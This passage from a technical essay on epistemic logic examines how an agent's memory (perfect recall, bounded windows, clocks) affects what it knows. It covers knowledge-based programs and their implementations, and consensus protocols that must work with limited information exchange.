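Each set has a single member, so a robot with perfect recall always knows the valve's position. It could also get this by counting the flashes, because the valve is open after an odd number and shut after an even number, but the information set gives it the same knowledge without a growing count. If the robot only needs to track the valve, two memory states are enough, one for "shut" and one for "open", and each flash switches between them.

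Again, no window is long enough. Once the window is full, the robot cannot tell whether an even or an odd number of flashes came before it, because the same k + 1 observations can follow either. A clock alone helps only at times 0 and 1, because from time 2 on, the valve could be in either position whether the lamp is dark or lit.

The four states can form fifteen non-empty sets, but only four of those sets occur here. All states in an information set share the current observation, so only six sets are possible, three with the lamp dark and three with it lit. The two missing from the table are {shut-dark, open-dark} and {shut-lit, open-lit}. They occur if the robot doesn't know how the valve was set at the start. The robot then alternates between these two sets as the lamp goes on and off, and even with perfect recall it never learns whether the valve is open.

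### Facts about the past

A robot that keeps only its information set can lose knowledge about the past. Suppose the valve starts shut, the lamp flashes at times 1 and 2, and the lamp is dark at time 3. A robot with perfect recall knows at time 3 that the valve has been open, because it was open at time 1. A robot that keeps only the information set no longer knows this, because the set at time 3 is {shut-dark}, the same as at time 0, when the valve had never been open.

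Bollig and colleagues explain the difficulty with an even simpler system. An event that the agent cannot see happens at the first step of one run but not of another. Both runs then reach the same state and stay there. The agent's information set contains only this state, but whether the event has happened depends on how the system got there, so the statement that it has happened has no definite truth value in the state itself.

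They fix this by tracking pairs, each consisting of a system state and a note of whether the event has occurred so far. In their example, the information set then contains two pairs with the same state, one marked "seen" and one marked "unseen", so the agent correctly counts as not knowing. For more complicated statements about the past, the note becomes the state of a finite automaton that reads the run alongside the system.

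In the valve example, the repair distinguishes {(shut-dark, never open)} at time 0 from {(shut-dark, has been open)} at time 3. The additional bit turns the fact about the past into a fact about the present state of a larger system, so the earlier argument applies to it. The bound on the number of sets rises from 2⁴ − 1 = 15 to 2⁸ − 1 = 255. The memory an agent needs to match perfect recall therefore depends on both the system and what the agent is supposed to know.

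### Forgetting

The robot with the inaccurate sensor, in the variant where it may stand still, illustrates forgetting. It stops when the sensor reads 3 or more, and the goal region covers positions 2, 3 and 4. In the earlier run, the robot reads 0, 2, 3 and 2 at times 0 to 3 and has been standing at position 2 since time 2. Here, the next two readings are 2 and 3, and the robot has a window of 1, so it remembers only the current reading and the previous one.

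| Time | Window | Positions left open | Does the robot know it is in the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | yes |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes |

At time 3 the earlier reading of 3 is still in the window, so the robot knows that it has halted in the region. At time 4 that reading has dropped out, leaving two readings of 2. The robot could also get these readings if it had been standing at position 1 and had never halted. Nothing moved between times 3 and 4, so the robot lost its knowledge only because the window dropped a reading. The axiom of perfect recall, K X φ → X K φ, fails here because at time 3 the robot knows that it will be in the region at the next step, but at time 4 it no longer knows that it is there.

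A window of k makes the loss rarer but doesn't prevent it. The robot still forgets that it has arrived after k + 1 readings below 3 in a row, which can happen at positions 2 and 3. A robot that has halted at position 4 never forgets, because the sensor never reads below 3 there. One bit that records whether any reading so far was 3 or more would prevent the loss completely. In this variant, a robot with perfect recall knows that it is in the region from its first such reading onwards and never before, so a robot with this bit knows just as much about whether it has arrived.

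An agent can also forget its own actions. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, describe an agent who goes left or right and arrives at one of two forks that look the same. At each fork one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but the second fork has the two roads swapped. If she remembered her first choice, she would know which road to take. Naumov and Tao assume that the description of a state includes every memory the agent has in it, and in this model the description leaves out her first choice, so she knows that one of the two roads leads to prosperity but not which one. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) uses the term "A-loss recall" for cases where players forget only their own actions.

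The best-known story about forgetting comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver wants to turn off at the second of two junctions. The junctions look alike, and when he comes to one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another. His local state is "at a junction" both times, so he knows that he is at one of the two junctions, but not which one. If he drives straight on at the first, his run includes both, and at the second he cannot tell the present moment from an earlier one in the same run.

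Game theorists call this *absent-mindedness* and define it using a game tree, which branches at every move. Their "information sets" are sets of nodes in this tree that the player cannot tell apart, whereas the information sets described above contain environment states. A player is absent-minded if some path through the tree visits the same information set twice. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes such cases by assuming that all players know how many actions have been played.

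A clock has the same effect for the driver if he reaches each junction at a fixed time. If traffic can delay him, he may reach the first junction in one run at the same time as he reaches the second in another, and then he cannot tell from the clock which junction he is at. A window of past views helps if it is long enough. Suppose there are ten moments of open road before each junction. With a window of 10, he has ten views of the road and one of the current junction in both places. With a window of 11, the first junction is still in the window when he reaches the second. One bit recording whether he has already passed a junction would be enough for roads of any length.

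Halpern (2003), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, objects to the way game trees represent such players. The modeller draws an ellipse around two nodes to show that the player can't tell them apart, but the ellipse doesn't show where the player's knowledge comes from. Halpern prefers local states because the modeller has to specify exactly what the player knows. If a poker player is forgetful, for instance, his local state leaves out some of the bets.

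Halpern's example is another of Piccione and Rubinstein's games. Chance first puts the player in one of two positions, which he can tell apart, and he either stops or goes on. If he goes on, he has to choose again, but by then he has forgotten where he started. The game tree therefore has an ellipse around the two nodes where he may make his second choice. Suppose he sometimes follows a plan to go on only from the first position and sometimes a plan to go on only from the second. At the second choice, he can work out where he started, and so which node he is at, only if his local state includes the plan he is following. The ellipse is correct for a player who doesn't remember his plan and wrong for one who does, so the modeller has to decide which player the game is about.

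## When a know-before-acting requirement survives a change of memory

An engineer who has checked a requirement on one view may want to rely on the result for an agent that remembers more or less. Whether she can depends on the form of the requirement and on whether the change of memory also changes what the agent does. The first case keeps the policy and all its runs fixed, so that only the view changes.

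### Plain facts stay known on a finer view

Let v and w be two views of the same runs, with w finer than v. Any two points with the same local state on w then also have the same local state on v. Let φ be a plain fact, possibly one with operators for time. Then:

If K φ is true at a point on v, it is also true at that point on w.

For the proof, suppose K φ is true at (r, m) on v, and take any point (r′, m′) that has the same local state as (r, m) on w. The two points also have the same local state on v, so φ is true at (r′, m′) on v. Since φ contains no K, its truth at (r′, m′) depends only on the run r′, so φ is also true there on w. This holds for every point the agent cannot distinguish from (r, m) on w, so K φ is true at (r, m) on w.

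The proof also works for some formulas that contain K. A formula is *positive* if it consists of plain facts joined by "and", "or", X, G, U and K, so that no K stands under a negation. Every positive formula that is true at a point on v is also true at that point on w. We can show this by starting with the formula's smallest parts and working outwards. Plain facts do not change between v and w, and the operators other than K preserve the property. For K ψ, the proof above applies because we have already shown that ψ is true on w at any point where it is true on v.

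*Positive Announcements* (2018) describes the positive formulas as the universal fragment of epistemic logic. They exclude ¬K φ because it is true only if φ is false at some point the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and an agent with a finer view may be able to rule that point out.

This is a case of a more general relation between models. In *Refinement Modal Logic*, Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2012) call one model a *refinement* of another if the situations in the two can be linked so that linked situations agree on the basic facts, and whatever an agent considers possible in the new model is linked to something it considered possible in the old one. When only the view becomes finer, linking every situation to itself meets both conditions. According to *To Be Announced* (2020), refinement preserves the positive formulas, and the converse relation preserves ignorance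 of facts.

### From knowledge to requirements

Suppose the know-before-acting requirement G(a → K φ) is true on v in every run, and let w be any finer view. Whenever the agent does a, it knows φ on v, so it also knows φ on w. The requirement is therefore true on w too.

The act-when-known requirement G(K φ → a) transfers in the other direction, from the finer view w to the coarser view v. If the agent knows φ at some point on v, it also knows φ there on w, and since the requirement is true on w, it does a.

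A requirement of ignorance, G(a → ¬K φ), allows the agent to take action a only while it does not know a secret φ. If the requirement holds on a finer view w, it also holds on a coarser view v, because whenever the agent knows the secret on v, it also knows the secret on w.

In the table, φ and ψ are plain facts, and K_A and K_B stand for the knowledge of agents A and B. "No" means the transfer can fail, not that it always does.

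| Requirement | Formula | From coarser to finer | From finer to coarser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety | G(a → φ) | yes | yes |
| Know before acting | G(a → K φ) | yes | no |
| Act when known | G(K φ → a) | no | yes |
| Act only in ignorance | G(a → ¬K φ) | no | yes |
| Act exactly when known | G(a ↔ K φ) | no | no |
| Know one fact but not another | G(a → (K φ ∧ ¬K ψ)) | no | no |
| A knows that B does not know, both views change | G(a → K_A ¬K_B φ) | no | no |

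"Ask for help whenever you do not know that the valve is shut" is a know-before-acting requirement, even though it is worded as a requirement about ignorance. Its formula, G(¬K shut → ask), is equivalent to G(¬ask → K shut), which means that the robot may refrain from asking only if it knows that the valve is shut. The requirement therefore transfers to finer views, with "not asking" as the action.

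### Two lights

The robot that sees the valve only at time 0, before the door closes, gives counterexamples to the know-before-acting, act-when-known and "exactly when" requirements. The robot has a green light on its back that it cannot see, and the light comes on at time 0 if the valve is shut. In one design, a latch keeps the light on from then on. In the other, the light flashes only at time 0. Let a stand for "the light is on".

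If the valve is shut, the robot knows this at every moment on the perfect recall view, but only at time 0 on the observational view. The requirements therefore come out as follows:

| Requirement | Latched, observational | Latched, perfect recall | Flash, observational | Flash, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(a → K shut) | false | true | true | true |
| G(K shut → a) | true | true | true | false |
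| G(a ↔ K shut) | false | true | true | false |

With the latch, the know-before-acting requirement holds on the finer view but not on the coarser one. With the flash, the act-when-known requirement holds on the coarser view but not on the finer one. The "exactly when" requirement fails to transfer from the finer view to the coarser one with the latch, and from the coarser view to the finer one with the flash.

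The latched light is a counterexample only because its latch stores information that the robot's observational local state lacks. If the agent's local state on the coarser view determines whether it does a, the know-before-acting requirement also transfers from finer to coarser views. When the requirement holds on the finer view, φ is true whenever the agent does a, so by Moses's theorem about preconditions, the agent also knows φ on the coarser view whenever it does a.

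A view can be the right one even if it leaves out what controls the action, because the requirement may be about someone else's knowledge. For example, a machine might be allowed to start only if a supervisor knows that the guard is in place. The supervisor's view is then the right one, even if the machine remembers the last inspection and the supervisor has forgotten it.

An "exactly when" requirement can still be checked for several views at once by splitting it into two implications. If G(a → K φ) is true on a coarse view and G(K φ → a) is true on a finer one, both are true on every view between them, and so is G(a ↔ K φ).

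### Knowing one thing but not another

An examiner may mark a script only if she knows that the candidate handed it in on time and she doesn't know whose it is. The candidate is Ann or Ben, and the script is on time or late, so there are four possible runs. The examiner sees the name at time 0, the date stamp at time 1, and only the answers from time 2 on. The answers look the same in all four runs. At time 2 she marks the script if it was on time.

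| Window | Knows at time 2 that it was on time | Knows at time 2 whose it is | Is the requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 or more | yes | yes | no |

The requirement is true only with a window of 1. The third column also shows that a requirement of ignorance can fail on a finer view. If the examiner only had to be ignorant of the name, she would pass with a window of 0 or 1 and fail with any longer one.

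Requirements of ignorance are common in computer security, where the agent is an attacker who watches a program's outputs. Ahmadian and Balliu, in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, require that the attacker never know more than the current policy allows. Consistent with the table, they prove that a program that meets this requirement against an attacker with perfect recall also meets it against weaker attackers, including those with bounded memory.

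Askarov and Chong seem to say the opposite in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, where they warn that a program may be secure against an attacker with perfect recall and insecure against a weaker one. But their condition restricts what the attacker *learns*, which is a change in his knowledge. Ahmadian and Balliu illustrate the difference with Alice, who watches a film on a streaming service and manages to watch it again after her subscription has ended. With perfect recall, she learns nothing from the second viewing, so the program meets the condition. If she remembers only her latest observation, and the screen has shown a menu in between, she learns the film's contents again and the program fails the condition.

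If f describes the contents of the film, the condition for the time after the subscription ends is G(X K f → K f), which means that if Alice will know f at the next step, she must already know it. K appears on both sides of the arrow, so transfer is not guaranteed in either direction. Ahmadian and Balliu prefer to restrict the knowledge itself. They object to changing the policy if Alice has perfect recall, because the new policy would forbid her to know something she already knows.

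### When one agent must know that another does not know

Suppose an exams officer may hand a script to the examiner only if she knows that he doesn't know whose it is. At time 0 the name is visible, and the officer sees whether the examiner reads it or has his back turned. From time 1 on, a sheet covers the name. The officer hands over the script at time 1 if the examiner had his back turned, and otherwise keeps it.

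| Officer's view | Examiner's view | Is the requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Observational | yes |
| Perfect recall | Observational | yes |
| Observational | Perfect recall | no |
| Perfect recall | Perfect recall | yes |

If the examiner has only his current observation, he never knows the name at time 1, and the officer knows this whatever she remembers. If he has perfect recall, he knows the name in the runs where he read it. An officer without memory can't rule out those runs, so she doesn't know that he is ignorant, even when he is.

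A finer view for the officer alone can never break this requirement. It doesn't change whether the examiner is ignorant, so the proof for plain facts applies to the officer's knowledge of that ignorance. A finer view for the examiner alone can break the requirement but never repair it. If the examiner gets perfect recall first and the officer gets it afterwards, the requirement goes from true to false and back to true, although the views only become finer. The requirement can therefore hold before and after both changes but fail in between, which cannot happen with an "exactly when" requirement.

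### When the agent uses the extra memory

So far the agent has behaved the same on every view. A real agent with more memory may act differently, which would change its runs.

Suppose a lamp is green exactly while a valve is shut, and someone may turn the valve at any step. The know-before-acting requirement is that a saw may run only while its controller knows the valve is shut. The controller runs the saw if its record contains a green lamp. With a window of 0, the record contains only the lamp's current color, so the saw runs exactly while the lamp is green, which satisfies the requirement.

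If the same controller has a window of 1 and the valve opens at time 5, the record at that moment is "green, red", so the saw keeps running for one step with the valve open. The requirement is then false on every view, because nobody can know that an open valve is shut. This does not contradict the proof, because the requirement would still have been true with the longer window if the saw had behaved as before.

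Giving one agent more memory can also break a requirement on another agent whose own memory and rule stay the same. Suppose a sensor without memory sends the message "shut" at every step when the lamp is green, which indicates that the valve is shut. A pump may run only while its controller knows that the valve is open. The controller sees only the current message and runs the pump when there is none, which is correct because silence means that the valve is open. The sensor is then given a memory and, to save power, reports only the valve's initial position and any later change. If the valve stays shut, the sensor sends nothing after its first message, and the pump starts. This violates the requirement even though every message was true, because the controller can no longer tell from silence that the valve is open.

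More memory does not reduce what an agent *can* guarantee because, as *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) points out, every finite-memory strategy is also a perfect-recall strategy. The saw's controller could have kept using only the latest entry in its record, which would have produced the old runs and still met the know-before-acting requirement. So if some policy meets the requirement with a given amount of memory, some policy will also meet it with more, although a particular program may stop meeting it when its memory increases.

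### A theorem about longer windows

Belardinelli and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that an existential formula that is true with a window of k is also true with a window of k + 1. Their existential formulas may contain "and", "or", K and operators such as EX φ, which means "φ holds at the next step of some possible continuation", but they may not contain negation.

The theorem assumes that basic facts are *monotone*, meaning that a fact true of a history is also true of every history that extends it. The proof applies this to histories extended further into the past, since a longer window adds older entries. For example, "the train has waited at the last three moments" is monotone in this sense, but "the train has been waiting at every moment in its memory" is not, because one older entry can make it false.

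This assumption is not enough, because in their framework a longer window can also change what happens. In their proof, they nevertheless treat a continuation that is possible with a window of k as one that is also possible with a window of k + 1.

A train that starts, waits and eventually leaves is a counterexample. It leaves as soon as its memory contains only waiting, and it never returns.

| Memory | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
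|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 0 | start | waiting | gone | gone | gone |
| Window of 1 | start | waiting | waiting | gone | gone |
| Window of 2 | start | waiting | waiting | waiting | gone |
| Perfect recall | start | waiting | waiting | waiting | waiting |

Let p be the fact that "gone" occurs somewhere in the memory. This is monotone, since adding older entries cannot make p false. The formula EX EX p means that p can be true two steps later. At time 0, the formula is true with a window of 0 and false with a window of 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

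Belardinelli and colleagues also conclude that existential formulas true with a finite window stay true with perfect recall. The train example is a counterexample to this too. "The train will eventually be gone" is true with every finite window but false with perfect recall, because the train then always remembers the start and never leaves.

The proof therefore needs the set of possible histories to stay the same. For EX and the other operators about continuations, the longer window must not remove any continuation that the shorter one allowed. For K φ, the longer window must not add any history, because φ might be false in a new history that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one.

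If each step depends only on the current state of the environment, both conditions hold and the theorem is correct. It is also correct once the window covers everything the rules use. For instance, the input language of Belardinelli and colleagues' model checker lets a rule refer to earlier states by their position. One of their examples sends an agent away if it has waited at the last two moments, and this rule has the same effect with every window of 1 or more.

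With fixed histories, the restriction to existential formulas is unnecessary. Theorem 1 does not cover G(a → K φ), because the formula is a claim about all continuations and contains a negation ("a → K φ" means "¬a or K φ"). But the negation applies only to the action, not to K, so if the window does not affect whether the agent does a, the requirement carries over by the earlier proof.

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2022) use a third truth value, "undefined", in *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities*, a later paper on what groups of agents can achieve. The statement that a group can achieve a goal counts as false only if the opposing agents have a strategy to prevent it. It is not enough that the group has no strategy with the given recall. A verdict of "true" or "false" therefore rests on a strategy that agents with more recall can still follow,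 and the researchers prove that such verdicts still hold when agents have more recall.

### Choosing the view for a test

A designer who doesn't know exactly how much an agent remembers should test a know-before-acting requirement on the coarsest view that might apply. If the agent passes on the observational view, it also passes under any memory map that keeps the current observation, including the clock view, every window and both kinds of perfect recall, provided that the runs are the same. An agent that fails on the observational view might still pass with memory, as in the latched light example.

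An agent that meets a know-before-acting requirement under perfect recall may fail it when it remembers less. If its actions never depended on what it now forgets, it behaves as before, and by Moses's theorem it still knows what it needs to know when it acts. If its actions did depend on that information, it has to act differently in at least some situations. The original test then covered runs that this agent does not produce, so the designer has to test it again.

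A requirement that an agent act when it knows something, or that it not know something, needs to be tested on the finest view the agent might have. An examiner who passes the test for blind marking when modelled without memory may still fail it if she takes notes.

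## Programs that act on what they know

A designer can write a program whose conditions test what the agent knows, with instructions such as "if you know that you are in the goal region, halt". Fagin and colleagues call this a *knowledge-based program*. The designer specifies what the agent must know before it acts and leaves open how the agent gets or stores that information.

Programs that act on what they know can be easy to prove correct. Suppose several agents share a printer that only one may use at a time. In *Symbolic Synthesis for Epistemic Specifications with Observational Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden have each waiting agent start using such a resource when it knows that no other agent will be using it at the next step. If two agents ever used the printer at once, then at the first moment this happened, at least one of them would have just started. One step earlier, that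 agent would have known that no other agent would be using the printer at that moment. This is impossible, because whatever an agent knows is true. The proof works whether the agents coordinate by passing a token or by raising flags.

### From knowledge tests to ordinary tests

A computer cannot run such a program as it stands. To evaluate the test "do you know φ?", one needs the set of possible runs, but which runs are possible depends on what the agent does, and that depends on the test. Huang and van der Meyden therefore treat a knowledge-based program as a specification, which an ordinary program may or may not implement:

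An ordinary program implements a knowledge-based program on a given view if it replaces each knowledge test with a test on the agent's local state that gives the same result at every point of the ordinary program's own runs.

An ordinary program that implements "if you know φ, do a; otherwise don't" must satisfy G(a ↔ K φ) in its own runs. For a fixed set of runs, this requirement is either true or false. But the designer is looking for a behaviour that makes it true, and there may be none, one or several.

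A robot with a button illustrates all three cases. The robot sees only a closed door. The valve behind the door is shut at time 0. Pressing the button opens the valve by the next step, and it then stays open. The table lists the implementations of three programs.

| Press the button if you know that the valve… | Observational view | Clock view |
|---|---|---|
| is shut | none | one: press at time 0 only |
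| will be shut at the next step | none | none |
| will be open at the next step | two: always press, or never press | infinitely many: press from time n on, for any n, or never press |

Under the first program, a robot on the observational view has the same local state at every moment, so it must either always press or never press. If it always presses, the valve is open from time 1 on, so the robot never knows that the valve is shut, and it should not have pressed. If it never presses, the valve stays shut and the robot knows this, so it should have pressed. Neither behaviour fits the program. A clock solves the problem, because the robot can then tell time 0 from later moments and so knows at time 0 that the valve is shut.

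Neither a clock nor perfect recall helps with the second program. If the robot presses at time 0, the valve will be open at the next step, so it should not press. If it doesn't press, the valve will still be shut, so it should press. The third program is consistent with either choice.

### When there is exactly one implementation

Huang and van der Meyden state that a program has exactly one implementation if the view is synchronous and the knowledge tests contain no temporal operators. The following construction shows why.

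1. The model fixes the possible states at time 0. With a synchronous view, the agent compares the actual point only with other points at time 0, so these states settle every test.
2. The tests settle what the agent does at time 0, and this settles which histories are possible up to time 1.
3. These histories settle every test at time 1, and so on for each later time.

The designer never has to guess what the agent will do later. Two ordinary programs can still differ on local states that never occur, but they behave the same way. A test such as "the valve will be open at the next step" breaks the construction because its truth at time 0 depends on what the robot is about to do. The observational view also breaks it, because at time 0 the agent may have to consider points at time 5 possible. A window of k can cause the same problem once it is full.

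### Halt if you know you are in the region

In one version of the earlier example, the robot with the inaccurate sensor moves forward at every step until it halts for good. Its knowledge-based program is "if you know that you are at position 2, 3 or 4, halt; otherwise keep moving."

On the clock view, the construction gives the implementation in three steps. At time 0 the robot is at position 0 in every run, so it moves on. At time 1 it is at position 1 in every run and moves on again. At time 2 it is at position 2 in every run and halts, whatever the sensor reads. Perfect recall leads to the same behaviour.

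On the observational view, an implementation is a set of readings at which the robot halts. Both "halt at readings 3, 4 and 5" and "halt at reading 3 only" are implementations. We can check this by hand by working out, for each rule, the positions at which each reading can occur.

| Reading | Positions if it halts at 3, 4 and 5 | Positions if it halts at 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
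| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 or more | never occurs | 5, 6, 7 |

In the middle column, every possible position lies in the region only at readings 3, 4 and 5. In the right-hand column, this is true only at reading 3. So under each rule, the robot halts at exactly the readings where it knows it is in the region.

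The rules differ because what the robot knows at readings 4 and 5 depends on whether it halts at them. If it does, it can never get past position 4, so at a reading of 4 it knows it is in the region and is right to halt. If it ignores these readings, it may already be at position 5 when it reads 4, so it doesn't know it is in the region and is right not to halt.

There is no implementation in between. If the robot halted on readings of 3 and 4 but not 5, it could read 5 at position 4, move on, and then read 4 at position 5, where it would halt without knowing it was in the region. If it halted on readings of 3 and 5 but not 4, the same failure could occur with a reading of 4 at position 4 and 5 at position 5.

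Under the naive rule from UNSW's manual, "Halt at reading 3 only", the robot can overshoot the region. Even then it obeys its knowledge-based program at every step, because it halts exactly when it knows that it is in the region. A designer who wants the robot to stop has to require that as well. In the printer problem, Huang and van der Meyden likewise add the requirement that every agent trying to get access eventually succeeds. Their tool computes all the implementations so that a designer can compare them, but this is slow in general. Even deciding whether an implementation exists is NEXPTIME-complete for their class of specifications, so the running time of any method grows exponentially in the worst case.

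Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, discuss weaker specifications, in which the ordinary test must guarantee knowledge but may be false when the agent has it. The agent must therefore know before it acts, but need not act whenever it knows. An implementation then always exists, because a robot required to know where it is before halting can satisfy the requirement by never halting. To avoid such useless solutions, Huang and van der Meyden choose the tests one at a time, using each choice to better estimate what the agents know before making the next.

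### When no finite memory is enough

Under perfect recall, a knowledge-based program without temporal operators has exactly one implementation, but there may be no machine with a fixed amount of memory that can carry it out. Huang and van der Meyden mention this problem when explaining why their programming language has no loops. Without loops, every program ends after a known number of steps, so the agent can have only finitely many different records.

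A single agent does not have this problem if its tests concern only the present state of a finite system, because its information set is enough to evaluate them and it knows which action it takes for each set.

With two agents, A and B, the information sets may no longer be enough. To work out which states can come next, A needs to know what B might do in each state A considers possible. That depends on B's information, so A must keep track of that too. But B's information includes what B thinks A might do, which depends on A's information. Each further step can add another layer for the agents to track. In some systems the layers eventually stop mattering, but in others no finite number of memory states can distinguish all the cases in which the agents have to act differently.

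The clock view always allows a finite implementation if the model has finitely many states and the tests contain no temporal operators. The set of states possible at time m then determines what every agent knows at time m, and therefore what the agents do and which states are possible at time m + 1. There are only finitely many such sets, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the sequence repeats. The agent therefore needs only a counter that eventually cycles, rather than a clock that runs forever, and the robot with the inaccurate sensor only has to count to 2.

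A real agent has finite memory, so a designer who writes "if you know φ" and means knowledge under perfect recall may be asking for something no real agent can do. She can limit the length of the task, as Huang and van der Meyden do. She can interpret K relative to the memory the agent actually has, and accept that the agent will act later or less often. Or she can use a test that passes only when the agent knows φ, but sometimes fails even when it does. I would expect designers to usually choose the test if unnecessary caution does little harm and a wrong action does a lot.

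### Agreement among processes that keep little

Research on consensus protocols has closely examined what agents can achieve with limited memory. In *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)*, Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) study n processes that each start with the value 0 or 1 and send one another messages in rounds. Time m is the moment after m rounds. Up to t processes may crash. A process may still send some of its messages in the round in which it crashes, but it sends none in later rounds. The surviving processes must all decide on the same value in the same round, and at least one process must have started with that value.

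For this task, a process must know more than that some process started with 0 before it decides on 0. When a survivor decides on 0, all the others do so in the same round, so each of them knows that all of them are deciding, each knows that each knows this, and so on without end. A fact with this property is *common knowledge* among the survivors. In the knowledge-based program, a process therefore decides 0 if it knows it to be common knowledge that some process started with 0; otherwise it decides 1 if it knows the same about 1; otherwise it waits.

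When the survivors acquire this knowledge depends on what the processes tell one another and what they keep. Alpturer and colleagues call the rules for both an *information exchange*. It includes a memory map, in which the messages a process receives play the part of the new observation. In the richest exchange, every process sends its whole local state in every round and stores everything it receives, so the states grow exponentially. Practical protocols keep far less:

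- In FloodSet, which comes from a textbook by Nancy Lynch, a process sends and keeps only the set of initial values it has heard of.
- In Counting FloodSet, it also counts the messages that failed to arrive in the latest round. A variant keeps the counts of all earlier rounds as well.
- In Vectorized FloodSet, it keeps a list of which process started with which value, and sends only what is new to it.
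- In SendWaste, which Alpturer and colleagues designed themselves, it keeps the set of values, the latest count of missing messages and one further number d, and sends the set and d.

Every process also keeps track of the time. In the table below, T stands for the smaller of t + 1 and n − 1. The last column applies the rules to ten processes of which at most five can crash, so T = 6. Four crash in round 1 before sending anything, and no others crash.

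| Information exchange | A process can decide at time m if… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | m ≥ T | 6 |
| Counting FloodSet | m ≥ T, or n − 1 messages were missing in the latest round | 6 |
| Counting FloodSet with all counts | m ≥ T, or n − 1 messages were missing in some round | 6 |
| Vectorized FloodSet | m > T − max(1, β), where β is the number of gaps in its list | 3 |
| SendWaste | m ≥ T − d | 3 |
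| Full information | m ≥ T − W, where W is the "waste" | 3 |

The rule for FloodSet depends on *clean rounds*, in which all survivors receive the same messages. After a clean round, they all hold the same set of values. At most t rounds can contain a crash, so one of the first t + 1 rounds must be clean, and Lynch's processes decide at time t + 1. If all but one of the n processes can crash, they can decide a round earlier. After n − 1 rounds, either there has been a clean round, or one process has crashed in each round and only one is left, so no disagreement is possible. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledence in Consensus Protocols*, found this earlier decision time with the model checker MCK, for example with three processes and two possible crashes. They used the clock view and included the processes' stored data in the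 observation so that the program would have only one implementation.

When the surviving processes must all decide in the same round, remembering the counts of all earlier rounds does not let them decide earlier in any run than they could with the latest count alone. When they may decide in different rounds, comparing two successive counts allows earlier decisions. So the usefulness of additional memory depends on the task as well as on the information it holds.

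Vectorized FloodSet does better in the example because everybody's list has four gaps. Alpturer and colleagues explain β in two ways, however. In their introduction it is the number of messages a process missed in round 1, and later it is the number of gaps now in its list. Only the later version can be right. Suppose that there are four processes, and that two of them crash in round 1 after reaching B but not A. If β counted the messages missed in round 1, A would decide at time 2 and B at time 3. If it counts the present gaps, B fills A's gaps in round 2 and both decide at time 3. (The rule also has to start at time 1, since at time 0 every list is empty except for the process's own value.)

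Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses introduced the idea of "waste". Crashes delay agreement most when they come one per round. If four processes crash in round 1, three of the crashes are wasted, and the survivors can decide three rounds earlier. Formally, the waste W is the maximum over k of the number of crashes the survivors jointly know of after k rounds, minus k. In SendWaste, a process estimates this difference for round m as the number of messages missing in that round, minus m, and d is the largest estimate it has made or received so far.

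The estimate can be too low when different survivors miss messages from different processes. If A hears nothing from C, and B hears nothing from D, the two jointly know of two crashes, but each has counted only one. In the next round no one hears from C or D, so each survivor counts two crashes, one round late. Alpturer and colleagues prove that SendWaste is never more than one round slower than Dwork and Moses's protocol. But its messages and memory have a constant size, while a process in the older protocol sends sets of up to t processes and stores sets of up to n.

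### The best use of a given exchange

A protocol is optimal only relative to the protocols it is compared with. In *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023) proposed comparing a protocol only with others that use the same information exchange. These protocols differ only in when the processes decide and what they decide, and one compares them in runs with the same initial values and failures.

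A protocol is *optimal* for an exchange if no other correct protocol with that exchange decides at least as early in every run and earlier in some. It is an *optimum* if it decides at least as early as every other correct protocol with that exchange in every run. An optimal protocol need not be an optimum, because two optimal protocols may each be faster than the other in some runs.

For all the exchanges in the table, an implementation of the knowledge-based program is an optimum. The proof needs the assumption that the processes' messages do not reveal their actions. Decisions then depend on what the processes know but do not affect it, so each process decides as soon as its information allows, without disadvantaging the others.

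Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, shows what can go wrong without this assumption. His counterexample has four processes, up to three of which may be faulty. A faulty process keeps running but may fail to send some of its messages. Until it decides, each process passes on any new values and a list of the processes it knows to be faulty. After deciding, it sends only empty messages, which show that it is still running.

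In the critical run, only process 4 is nonfaulty. Processes 1, 2 and 3 each fail to send process 1 its message in round 1. Process 1 counts as sending a message to itself, so it learns that it is faulty too.

A process in this model may not know whether it is faulty, so the knowledge-based program tests whether the process knows that, *if* it is not faulty, the sound processes have the required common knowledge. Process 1 is faulty, which makes the test trivially true, so it decides in round 2 and sends only empty messages from then on. Process 4 never learns of the failures, so the run looks to it like one in which nothing has gone wrong, and in such a run it cannot decide as early as round 3.

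Van der Meyden compares this with a protocol in which a process waits until time 4 unless it learns that all the others are faulty. Process 1 no longer withholds information. It passes on its list of faulty processes in round 2, so process 4 learns that it is the only nonfaulty process and decides in round 3.

The knowledge-based program is therefore not an optimum for this exchange, but it is still optimal, because the rival protocol gains its speed by making process 1 wait. That delay matters little, since process 1 is faulty and nobody needs its decision. To do better, process 1 would have to test how its decision will affect what process 4 learns. Van der Meyden notes that a program with such a test would have to refer to the future, and would then no longer be guaranteed to have exactly one implementation.

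## What it costs to check each kind of knowledge

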